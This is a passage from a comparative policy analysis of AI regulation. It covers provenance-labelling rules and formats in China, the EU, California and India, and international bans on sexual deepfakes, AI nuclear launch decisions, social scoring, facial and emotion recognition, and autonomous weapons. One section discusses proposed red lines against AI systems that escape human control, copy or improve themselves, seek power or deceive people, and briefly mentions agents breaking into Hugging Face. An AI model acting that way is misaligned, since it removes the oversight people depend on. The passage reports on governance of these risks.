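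Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generating systems must add a hidden mark to their output. Those that use the systems must visibly disclose deepfakes, and also AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

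A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and the European Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged it adequate. Signatories promise to use both signed, time-stamped metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is robust enough. They must also offer the public a free way to detect their marks. According to IPTC (2026), fact checkers currently have to upload an image to each AI company's system, so the code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together.

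California's AI Transparency Act was due to start in January 2026, but an amendment moved it to August. It requires companies to offer users a visible label and to add a hidden mark whether or not users choose the label. From January 2027, large platforms will have to detect marks that follow a widely adopted specification, tell users when they are present, and avoid knowingly removing them. India's rules for online services, amended in February 2026, require AI generation tools to add both a prominent label and a hidden mark. Platforms with at least five million registered users in the country must ask uploaders whether a video is AI-made and use technical means to check the answer.

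These rules can be divided into the four fixed layers. The format layer covers how the mark is written, and the threshold layer covers which content needs one. The recipient layer covers who can read the mark and what they learn about who made the content. The consequence layer covers penalties and the duties of platforms.

### Rival formats

All four governments want software to recognise AI-made files, and no government has a principled reason to care what a metadata field is called. They would benefit greatly from using the same format, because files cross borders constantly. Yet China has written its own. Its hidden label is a field with "AIGC" in its name, followed by seven values in a fixed order. A cybersecurity standards committee has specified where to put the label in JPEG, PNG and other image files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification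 Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content*.

C2PA has the strongest position in Europe and the United States. C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 of its members and affiliates have live uses of Content Credentials. The EU's code names no product, but IPTC thinks that only C2PA meets the code's description of signed metadata. IPTC has an interest here, since C2PA uses IPTC's vocabulary for describing how an image was made. C2PA has also taken its specification to ISO, where it is now a draft standard, *Authenticity of Information* (2025). According to *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a notice from the association of information scientists ASIS&T, the draft is on a fast track and will go straight to publication if the vote is positive. An ISO number would make it easier for governments to adopt the format without seeming to endorse a group of mostly Western companies.

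A C2PA record must be signed, while the Chinese standard only reserves a field for an optional signature. Anyone could therefore discredit a genuine photograph by typing a false AI label into its metadata. Chinese law forbids this, but the standard does not prevent it.

Yu Yonghe, who heads the regulator's technology bureau, explains in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* that regulators wanted a method small websites could afford. They therefore left watermarks optional and require only the last platform that carried a file to be named in it. These are reasonable engineering compromises with no political doctrine behind them.

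The choice of format is therefore a mild distributional conflict. A company that has built software around one version would rather not rebuild it, but it can write both. ByteDance must use the Chinese field in China, while TikTok, the international app it created, joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026, according to C2PA. As the sorting predicts, neither version has replaced the other so far, and there is still no common translator between them.

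### Whom the mark identifies

All four sets of rules would let a reader find out which company's system made a file, at least when the company signs its metadata. None requires the hidden mark to name the person who used the system, so the most sensitive question appears to be settled on paper.

California's law distinguishes details about the AI system from details that could identify a user, and the free detection tool that companies must offer may not reveal details that could identify a user. The EU's code tells signatories to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, and encourages them to store any they include separately from the AI mark. WITNESS (2026), a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, had asked for similar limits during the code's drafting, and for people to be able to have their personal data removed.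 Somebody filming police violence, for example, may need to prove that a video is genuine without revealing their identity.

Yu instead gives priority to tracing. The Chinese system is meant to establish which content is AI-made, "who generated it" and where, and to make files traceable from creation to publication. Yu's examples of its benefits include detecting forged evidence in court and fake photographs in refund claims. These are ordinary reasons to want tracing, and a European retailer might want it too, so the disagreement is over how much anonymity to give up for it.

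### Platforms and satire

China and India impose the most duties on platforms. A Chinese platform must check each file's metadata and add a visible notice if it finds an AI label. If there is no label but the user says they used AI, or the platform detects traces of it, the notice must describe the content as possibly AI-made or suspected of being AI-made. Yu argues that platforms do not have to run detectors on everything, although regulators have told them to improve their detection.

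Detecting AI-generated content by guesswork produces many mistakes at scale. OCPL reports that Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day. If one in ten were AI-made, a detector that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would miss 1.3 million AI videos a day and flag nearly 1.2 million human ones. Real detectors often do worse. Commercial detectors that scored 91 per cent on fully AI-made images dropped to 55 per cent when AI had changed only part of a picture. Some Chinese artists now livestream themselves drawing to prove that they did the work.

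The EU requires much less of platforms under Article 50. Platforms that only host other people's content generally fall outside its labelling duties, although a separate law makes the largest ones deal with deepfakes (Garina, 2026, *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*). California will require platforms to read marks on content, but not to judge whether unmarked content is AI-generated.

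Part of this difference comes from the expense of a checking system, and the rest from disagreement over how far a state should control what people post. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts, with impersonation and harm to minors among its targets. Most governments would share those two aims. But MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) reports that the regulator has also cited missing AI labels in a crackdown on accounts that post about politics and current affairs. A labelling law that police can use against political commentary differs from one that warns viewers about fakes, even if the two have the same wording.

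Governments disagree more openly about satire. The EU allows a lighter disclosure for artistic, satirical and fictional works so that the label does not spoil them, though Garina notes that nobody has explained in detail what a lighter disclosure looks like. China's measures contain no exception for satire. Users can ask a service for output without a visible label, but must still declare the use of AI when they publish it. India's rules exclude routine editing and content that nobody would mistake for reality, but have no express exception for realistic parody.

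American courts have treated the question as one of free speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a separate Californian law on election deepfakes, which had required a label on parodies that would have filled the entire screen of one plaintiff's video. The ruling came before the AI Transparency Act took effect, so it is good evidence that objections to compulsory labels on satire are about principle and would remain if labels became cheaper. The disagreement over the threshold is a value conflict for satire but not elsewhere, since no government has objected to labelling, for example, an AI-generated impersonation of a bank manager.

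### One video in four places

Suppose a small studio uses a popular AI generator to make a 30-second video in which a real government minister sings an apology for the state of the roads. The studio wants to publish the same file in China, the EU, California and India.

The visible label is the easier part. The Chinese standard is the most exact, so the studio can start from it. It requires letters at least 54 pixels tall in a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame. A corner caption reading "AI-generated" in Chinese and English throughout the video would probably meet the Chinese, European and Indian requirements. California requires only that the generator offer such a label.

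To add the hidden mark, the company behind the generator would first write the Chinese field, with the code for AI-made content, the company's name and a content number. It would then add a C2PA record with the system, version, time and identifier that California requires, sign the whole file and insert a watermark. The Chinese field has to be written before the file is signed, because adding it afterwards would look like tampering. No single format would meet every rule, since China prescribes its own and the EU's code calls for a signed one, but one file can hold both, so a company could comply with all the rules mostly by combining their requirements.

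The first problem comes after upload, when a Chinese platform must write its own name and content number into a video's metadata, which is likely to break the C2PA signature. If a viewer then downloads the video and posts it in France, French software may report tampering even though everyone obeyed the law. The platform could fix this by signing a new record that includes the change. Engineers on both sides could agree on that in a few meetings, and neither government would have to give up anything it cares about.

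Other difficulties have no engineering solution. A permanent caption gives up the lighter treatment that European law allows for satire, so a studio that makes a single version weakens the joke. If the minister is Chinese, the video could carry a label that satisfies all four sets of rules and still be illegal in China. The *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in AGORA's translation, forbid synthetic content that harms the nation's image and require services to keep to "the correct political direction". Similarly, labelling a sexual deepfake does not make it legal in Europe.

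### Does a shared format make people easier to trace?

Dividing labelling into layers implies that the format is the harmless part. Critics can reply that a common format makes content easier to trace, so agreeing on one already helps anyone who wants to find the author of an unwelcome video.

Under China's rules, an official who has an AI-generated file can trace it to a person even though the file doesn't name the user. The hidden label holds the service's name and a unique content number, and the service keeps logs. The 2022 provisions require the service to verify each user's real identity, for example through a mobile phone number or identity card, and to give inspectors technical and data support. The official can use the content number to find the log, the log to find the account, and the account to identify the person.

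California and India require a unique identifier too. It does less harm in California, where no general law makes AI services check their customers' identity cards and the public detection tool has to withhold personal details. The same identifier can thus be almost harmless in one place and dangerous in another. A common format would also make large-scale tracing easier. To trace an unmarked video, an investigator would have to ask every AI company whether its system was the source. If all files used the same format, software could read the company's name and the identifier from every file on a platform.

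The usual reply is that identity fields can be optional. C2PA allows redaction, and JPEG Trust, a related ISO draft for images, has sections on anonymising and redacting records. This answers part of the objection, but a government can make an optional field compulsory once the software supports it, and platforms can treat files without one as suspicious. A rule that makes only identity fields optional would also leave the content number in place, and recorded prompts may identify a person if they mention a workplace or home town.

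On the other hand, China built its tracing system without any shared format, and a boycott of C2PA would not make Chinese users safer. The danger to users is greater in countries that adopt foreign standards and could not have designed such a system themselves. When those countries adopt the standard, committee members who call the content number a mere technical detail would be making the kind of choice that critics of standards bodies complain about.

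A format could avoid much of the problem by using a number that doesn't identify the user. The company could generate the number at random and delete its link to the customer's account after, say, 30 days. The mark would still prove that an AI system made the file, which is all a viewer needs to know. Logging, which the EU's code treats as a supplement to other marks, according to the law firm PLMJ, need not include the customer's name either.

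Governments would disagree about the 30-day period. China requires services to keep logs for at least six months when they supply content without a visible label. Victims of fraud may also want a long period, because many discover a deepfake scam only after their money is gone. India's rules require services to warn users that a victim may learn an offender's identity. People who post videos criticizing a government would want any record linking them to the videos deleted at once.

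## Which bans on AI uses do countries share?

Some AI-made videos are illegal even if they are labeled as AI-made. In 2025 and 2026, governments agreed on some bans faster than on any test or form, although bans look like the requirement most likely to divide them. A government that forbids something usually says that it is wrong, but governments can agree on that too.

Two governments can run into four problems when they try to share a ban. They may disagree about whether the practice is wrong (the value), what the ban covers (the definition), or who is exempt (the exceptions). Even if they agree on all three, they may have no way to check whether anyone obeys. The definition and the exceptions both belong to the threshold layer. Checking depends on who learns of a breach and what consequences follow.

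The European Union has a longer list of bans than most. Article 5 of the AI Act, which began to apply in February 2025, originally banned eight practices: harmful manipulation, exploiting people's age, disability or poverty, social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, building face databases by scraping pictures, reading emotions at work or school, inferring traits such as religion from people's bodies, and live facial recognition by police in public places. The EU added two more bans in July 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls the Act the first law to draw "red lines", a common term for limits that AI systems must never cross.

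### Sexual images

The two additions cover fake intimate images of real people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, explains that neither was in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. After that proposal, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, posted large numbers of pictures of real women that the chatbot had altered to make them appear undressed. The following spring, the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a ban.

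Other governments were already acting against fake intimate images. The American Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone without consent, including one made with AI. It passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2 and became law in May 2025. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. In June 2025, Britain made it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult or ask someone else to do so, and it brought the offence into force in February 2026 after the Grok scandal. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. China relies on older laws. Its criminal code forbids producing and selling obscene material for profit, its civil code forbids forging a person's likeness, and its 2022 provisions on synthetic content require services that edit faces or voices to have users obtain the consent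 of the person shown.

These governments hold different views of sexual morality. The EU's lawmakers describe the images as sexual violence and appeal to the victim's dignity and autonomy, so an AI-made nude is lawful if the person in it has explicitly agreed. In China, selling pornography is illegal even with consent. The American law mainly covers publication and leaves rules on making images of adults to the states. The laws overlap on the case that caused the outcry, in which a stranger publishes a fake nude of a woman without her consent. Sunstein described this kind of agreement, in which people agree on a practice but not on the reasons for it.

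The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) limits its ban on adult images to realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity. Only the person has to look realistic, not the setting, so the ban covers a lifelike nude of a real woman on the moon but not a cartoon of her. Apps for trying on clothes remain legal if they expose nothing, or if the person consents to what they expose. Someone may change the background of an existing intimate picture, but not remove more clothing from it.

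A company breaks the rule if it sells a system meant for making such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without much technical modification, if the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. A user breaks it only by making the images on purpose. The lawmakers acknowledge that the ban restricts free expression and defend it as "closely tailored". Its narrow scope also makes it easier for other countries to copy, because the ban does not cover most of what a government devoted to free speech would want to protect.

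Countries differ more over images of children who do not exist. The EU's ban includes wholly synthetic material, with exceptions for police investigations and for testers checking whether a model will produce it. In the United States, prosecutors rely largely on obscenity law for such images because of a 2002 Supreme Court ruling. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing, at home, obscene AI-made images of children. The judge cited a 1969 precedent that protects the private possession of obscene material. Other charges against the man stood, and the government appealed. The EU and the United States both support the ban, and their disagreement is limited to an exception for private possession.

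Checking compliance is the weakest part of these bans. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the biggest sites for undressing people in photographs were still online when the ban took effect on 2 December. He and his co-author, Benjamin Shultz, had tested the ten most popular sites, which together draw millions of visitors a month. They uploaded a lifelike AI-made picture of a woman to each, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). Eight sites removed clothing, and six undressed her completely for free. The only safeguard was a box that users ticked to say they had consent, although companies that sell such tools are expected under the regulation to be able to collect and demonstrate consent reliably.

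An audit from the first days of a ban can't show how well authorities will enforce it. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the Act's labelling rules. But a fine deters only an operator that a regulator can identify and reach. The country hosting a site may condemn the images as strongly as the EU does and still make no effort to shut the site down.

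### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022.

The ban on letting AI decide whether to start a nuclear war covers one of the most serious uses of AI. It was probably easy to agree on because neither leader had to give anything up. A leader who wants to make that decision personally wants to do so whatever the other side does. In the two-number model, d was zero because both countries already had the rule before they agreed on it.

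The wording leaves unclear whether AI may detect incoming missiles, rank possible responses or draft the order. If a system detected an attack with 90 per cent confidence and the president had ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision, but would be relying on a warning that nobody had time to check.

Neither government can check what software the other runs in its command bunkers, which are among its most secret places. A country that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want a system that could retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a similar system, Perimeter, in the 1980s, although by most accounts a few officers still had to approve the launch. Fear of an accident gives every nuclear power a strong reason to keep humans in control of launches whatever other countries do, so this rule needs less checking than most arms agreements. The understanding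 is only a statement by two leaders, and Russia did not join it.

### Social scoring

The EU bans social scoring only when it leads to bad treatment that is either unrelated to the setting the data came from or disproportionate, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Prohibited AI Practices*. A bank can therefore refuse a loan to a woman who has missed repayments, but it would probably be illegal for a city to use the bank's rating to refuse her child a nursery place.

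China's social credit system is also less unified than its reputation suggests, with no single national score for each citizen. Much of it consists of blacklists and records on companies. One blacklist bars people who have not obeyed court judgments from buying plane or high-speed train tickets. Some cities have experimented with points, including Rongcheng, in Shandong province, which gave each resident 1,000 to start with.

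Barring a debtor from flying seems like the kind of unrelated punishment that the European ban is meant to prevent. But an official can run a blacklist without AI, so Article 5 might not apply. The Chinese government would also describe the travel ban as enforcing a court judgment, and European courts have harsh ways to enforce judgments too. The dispute is therefore partly over the definition and partly over whether the state should reward and punish lawful conduct. A better definition would not settle the second disagreement.

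The United States has no federal ban, but since January 2026 a Texas law has forbidden state and local government bodies to use AI for social scoring. The ban is plainly about values, yet the law, passed by a Republican legislature, includes both of the EU's conditions in nearly the same words. The EU's ban also applies to private companies.

Many more countries agree on paper. In November 2021, 193 countries adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. The recommendation states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". UNESCO's members at the time included China and Russia but not the United States, which had left at the end of 2018, rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

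The recommendation is not binding, and it defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance. A government that watches its whole population can call this public security and claim to comply. The sentence does not establish even a shared vocabulary, by the three-step measure, and it comes close to what Drezner calls a sham standard.

The recommendation may still have some value. No member was willing to defend mass surveillance under that name, so governments that practise it have to argue about whether the words apply to them. Lawyers and journalists there can quote a text that their own government accepted, if they are free to do so. It would be worth much more if a member had closed a surveillance programme because of it, but no well-known case exists.

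### Live facial recognition

Article 5 forbids police to identify people by their faces in real time in public places, with exceptions. The text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, allows the practice where it is strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as a targeted search for victims of abduction or trafficking. Modulos, which sells compliance software, summarises the other exceptions as serious and imminent threats and certain listed crimes. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours.

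This ban does not apply uniformly even inside the EU. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the limits on police use rest on the EU's powers over data protection, while the other bans rest on its powers over the internal market. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from much EU law on policing, so the limits on police use do not bind them.

In China, measures that took effect in June 2025 allow facial recognition equipment in public places only where public security requires it and a clear sign is posted. They forbid it in hotel rooms, public toilets and changing rooms. But the measures do not limit its use to listed crimes, and the police do not need a judge's approval.

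Democracies also disagree about police use of facial recognition. London's police regularly use it to scan crowds for wanted people. San Francisco forbade its own departments to use it in 2019, while in New Orleans a private camera network sent live alerts to police until 2025. The United States has no general federal law on the technology.

All of these governments would allow police to use live facial recognition to look for a kidnapped child, but they would disagree about using it to find a man wanted for shoplifting. London's police may put him on their list, but theft is not among the crimes for which the European law allows such searches. The disagreement is therefore mostly about exceptions and who approves them. The underlying value question is whether people in a crowd have a right not to be identified by the state. Better technology would not settle this, because a system that never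 made a mistake would end wrongful arrests caused by misidentification but would also make it easier to follow everyone.

### Emotions and political opinions

The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Its lawmakers objected that the science behind the systems is weak and that pupils and employees are in a poor position to refuse. In 2018 a school in Hangzhou, China, installed cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds to record whether they looked attentive, happy or upset. It suspended the system after public criticism, so some Chinese parents evidently shared the Europeans' objections. American employers can use such systems if they obey other laws, such as those on discrimination.

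China has also proposed emotion recognition as a safeguard. Under a draft rule of December 2025, companion chatbots would have to detect when users were becoming dependent or distressed, and intervene. European law allows this because its ban covers only workplaces and schools. Governments therefore disagree more about where emotion recognition may be used than about the technology in general. They might also move closer together as evidence accumulates, since there would be little reason to buy systems that don't work, and if the systems work well, the European objection would rest only on the imbalance of power.

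On political content, however, governments want opposite things. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a Chinese technical document on the security of generative AI. It required services to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" requests three times in a row or five times in a day. Illegal requests included calls to overthrow the state. An American law with the same effect would violate the First Amendment. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans companies from using people's faces or other biometric data to infer their political opinions.

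In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology to avoid. The order applies to what the government buys, not to what citizens may ask or publish, but it shows why "neutral" would be a hard word to use in an international rule.

### Autonomous weapons

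Most governments say that a machine should not choose and kill people without human control. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for such a resolution and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. General Assembly resolutions are not binding, however, and states have held their main negotiations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

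Defining autonomous weapons was long one of the main obstacles to banning them. In 2018 China declared support for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them by five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. An army could avoid such a ban by adding an off switch. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, as a first step towards possible treaty talks.

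At the convention's review conference in November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked delegates for a binding instrument on killer robots with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Inter Press Service's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a text. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States.

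The same forum, under the same rule, banned blinding laser weapons in 1995. Armies gave up little, because they could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Autonomy is worth much more to them. A drone that can pick its own target can still complete an attack when an enemy jams its radio link.

A ban would also be hard to verify. A manufacturer can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one with a software update, and the two may look identical. In the earlier example from Fearon's model, a state with an equal share of the benefits complies with a treaty only if others would detect cheating within about seven years. Autonomous software in a warehouse could stay secret for longer. Its use in battle is easier to detect because the other side may recover and examine the wreckage, so a ban on use has better prospects than a ban on possession.

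Willing states could also write a treaty without the major powers, as they did in 1997 with anti-personnel landmines after talks under the convention had produced only weak limits. The United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states began withdrawing from the landmine treaty. Their governments still considered landmines harmful, but they feared a Russian attack, which made the treaty more dangerous for them to keep.

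### AI that escapes or improves itself

No government has said that it wants an AI system to escape human control. Twenty-nine governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, which mentions "unintended issues of control". Wasil and Durgin found similar worries among experts in both countries. The Chinese document on generative AI told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, or copy or modify themselves. Wasil and Durgin say they looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection shows that the concern exists in both countries but not how common it is.

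Scientists have gone further than governments. In Beijing in March 2024, a group including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed five red lines. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists them as autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with making weapons, cyberattacks and deception. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former politicians, called on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. No such agreement was in place by early December. The institute, which campaigns for one, finds that no existing initiative has a way to verify or enforce compliance.

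The scientists' wording shows how hard the definitions are. They proposed that no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Suppose a company's model writes changes to its successor, and one engineer approves 480 of them in an eight-hour day, spending an average of one minute on each. Whether this crosses the line depends on what counts as approval. Their line on cyberattacks applied only where a system could cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 caused limited losses, so the breach alone would not prove that they had crossed it.

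On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI was approaching the point of improving itself without human direction, and proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

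Only the guardrail about stepping in resembles a ban, and its text does not yet say what developers must refrain from doing. The final text may be no more precise, because the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China and Russia. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A government could therefore sign the compact sincerely and still be unable to keep its promise, a problem that inspection cannot solve.

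In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced development. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), in the magazine Reason, objects to the bill's definition and reports that Casar considers a narrower ban on self-improving AI a priority for the next Congress. The narrower ban would be easier to defend, though its drafters would still have to decide how it applies to engineers who use AI in their work.

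President Trump's objection is more general. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). He opposes a legal duty with consequences, not the principle of keeping AI under control, and his administration has published guidance on incidents in which agents escape their limits. Governments can therefore share that principle for years without agreeing on a rule, and Washington would probably accept a voluntary compact much more readily than a treaty.

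### Why bans about values can still converge

The assumption that bans divide governments by their values holds clearly for political content and only in part for the others.

| Ban | Main source of disagreement | What governments share |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children, or of others without consent | Checking | Similar rules on the central cases |
| Machines deciding to use nuclear weapons | Definition and checking | One sentence, between the US and China |
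| Social scoring | Definition, and partly value | A UNESCO sentence, and close wording in the EU and Texas |
| Live facial recognition by police | Exceptions, and partly value | Little |
| Emotion recognition | Exceptions | Little |
| Political content | Value | Nothing on the disputed part |
| Autonomous weapons | Checking and legal force | A text defining the weapons |
| AI that escapes or improves itself | Definition and checking | A general aim |

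A rule about values need not cause a value conflict, because governments often hold the same values. A government that already condemns fake nudes of real people loses almost nothing by banning them. Analysts could have predicted this agreement well before the laws of 2025, because most countries already punished child abuse images and many punished publishing real intimate pictures without consent.

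Reformers can also lower the switching loss by narrowing a ban. The EU left out cartoons and consenting adults. The Texas law on scoring applies to public bodies but not private companies. Each cut removes someone's objection, but after enough cuts the ban will cover nothing that anyone was doing. China's definition of autonomous weapons makes a ban too narrow in this way.

Governments with different values also tend to resist bans that restrict the state. Bans on sexual deepfakes mostly restrict private people and companies. Bans on scoring, live facial recognition and autonomous weapons restrict police forces, ministries and armies, and governments insist on exceptions to them or avoid binding text. The nuclear understanding also restricts the state, but in a way that its leaders already wanted. So when a government says that a ban offends its principles, it may be protecting its own powers.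 The two motives are hard to separate, but if a government forbids its companies to do what its police routinely do, that is some evidence that it is protecting its powers.

Anyone who wants other countries to adopt these bans should therefore offer them one at a time. A country asked to accept all of Article 5 of the EU AI Act would have to give up social scoring and live facial recognition to join the ban on sexual deepfakes, and might refuse the whole article. Drafters avoided this problem in the cybercrime convention by moving the most disputed ban into a separate protocol.

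## Does the sorting predict agreement better than power, cost or rivalry?

By late 2026 governments had agreed on some layers of each requirement and not on others, so we can count how often the sorting was right. The table covers sixteen layers, four for each requirement. For bans it lists practices instead, because a ban has no form to fill in. It omits the ban on political content because the same dispute already appears under incidents and testing. It also omits penalties for failing to report an accident, because a country gains almost nothing from matching its neighbour's fines and the sorting makes no prediction in such cases.

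A hit means that the whole prediction came true, and a half means that part of it did.

| Requirement | Layer | Type | Predicted | Found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Form | Pure coordination | Quick agreement, then use | OECD form in two years, little use | Half |
| | Threshold for harm | Distributional conflict | Rival versions, with offers | Rival versions, no offers | Half |
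| | Illegal content | Value conflict | No shared text | None | Hit |
| | Sharing of reports | Enforcement problem | Vague text | Voluntary channels | Hit |
| Testing | Method | Pure coordination | Quick agreement, then use | Guidance in 20 months, for automated tests only | Half |
| | Political questions | Value conflict | No shared text | None | Hit |
| | Pass mark | Value conflict | No shared text | None | Hit |
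| | Access and results | Enforcement problem | Vague text | Outside tests "where appropriate" | Hit |
| Provenance | Format | Distributional conflict | Rival versions, with offers | Two formats, no offers | Half |
| | User's identity | Value conflict | No shared text | No law puts the name in the mark | Miss |
| | Satire | Value conflict | No shared text | None | Hit |
| | Platform checks | Value conflict, partly cost | No shared text | None | Hit |
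| Bans | Sexual deepfakes | Enforcement problem, shared values | Shared text, weak practice | Similar laws, sites still online | Hit |
| | Nuclear launch | No switching loss | Quick agreement | One sentence, two countries | Hit |
| | Scoring, faces, emotions | Value conflict, in part | Shared words, no shared text | One UNESCO sentence | Hit |
| | Weapons, AI that escapes | Enforcement problem | Vague text | Definitions and aims | Hit |

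The sorting gets eleven cases right, four half right and one wrong. In all four half-right cases, it predicted that governments would want a common rule, but they made less effort to get one than predicted. Few authorities use the OECD's accident form. Europe and the American states define a reportable incident differently, and a distributional conflict like this should involve bargaining, but neither side has offered the other terms. The wrong case is the user's identity, where the sorting predicted that a value conflict would keep the texts from agreeing. The conflict exists, but it is not about the mark, because the Chinese authorities can get the user's name from the service's logs.

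A forecaster who knew nothing about coordination or values, and always predicted that governments would fail to produce a common instruction clear enough to follow, would be right for eleven of the sixteen layers. The exceptions are the accident form, the test method, the user's identity, sexual deepfakes and nuclear launch. The sorting predicted a common instruction in four of those five cases and in no others, so it is right for fifteen layers. But two of the four are bans, and once governments have passed a ban, it is easy to see that they shared the values behind it. Without those two, the sorting is right for thirteen of the fourteen remaining layers and the forecaster for eleven.

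Several entries are matters of judgement. The pass mark counts as a value conflict, although governments may not know what a dangerous score is. The UNESCO sentence on social scoring counts as too vague to follow, while the American and Chinese sentence on nuclear weapons counts as clear enough. The correct predictions on illegal content and political questions both come from the Chinese government's control of political speech, so they are closer to one success than two. Whoever assigned the types also knew most of the outcomes. A fairer test would have different people assign the types and judge the outcomes, as Koremenos did.

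### Two outside comparisons

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, collected rules up to July 2026 from the EU and nineteen countries, excluding the United States and China. They weren't testing any theory of coordination, so their findings are a useful check on the table. They conclude that these places "converge on form, but diverge on force", where form means the subjects the rules address, such as testing and incident reporting. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law.

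Schwab and colleagues' results on testing fit the sorting well. The 136 provisions they found on evaluation name sixteen kinds of test or check, from red-teaming to certification. Most don't define a failing score. Incident reporting looks similar, since only 3 of 27 provisions state both a deadline and a penalty. But Schwab and colleagues attribute the differences to the institutions each country started with, not to disagreement about what matters. They also warn against reading too much into legal texts. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", so a voluntary text in Japan can have more effect than a binding one elsewhere.

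*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of the United States and China. It covers 44 documents gathered in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards and company papers. Researchers read each document line by line in its original language, sorted 430 passages into categories of risk and of governance, and graded how far the two countries' passages agreed. Overlap was strong if most or all of the material matched, moderate if it matched with important differences, and weak if most of it differed.

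| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting stakeholders |
| Moderate | Weak robustness, bias, unexplainable models, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Watermarking, evaluations, adversarial testing, external auditing, licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, information disclosure, input controls, liability, pilots and testbeds |

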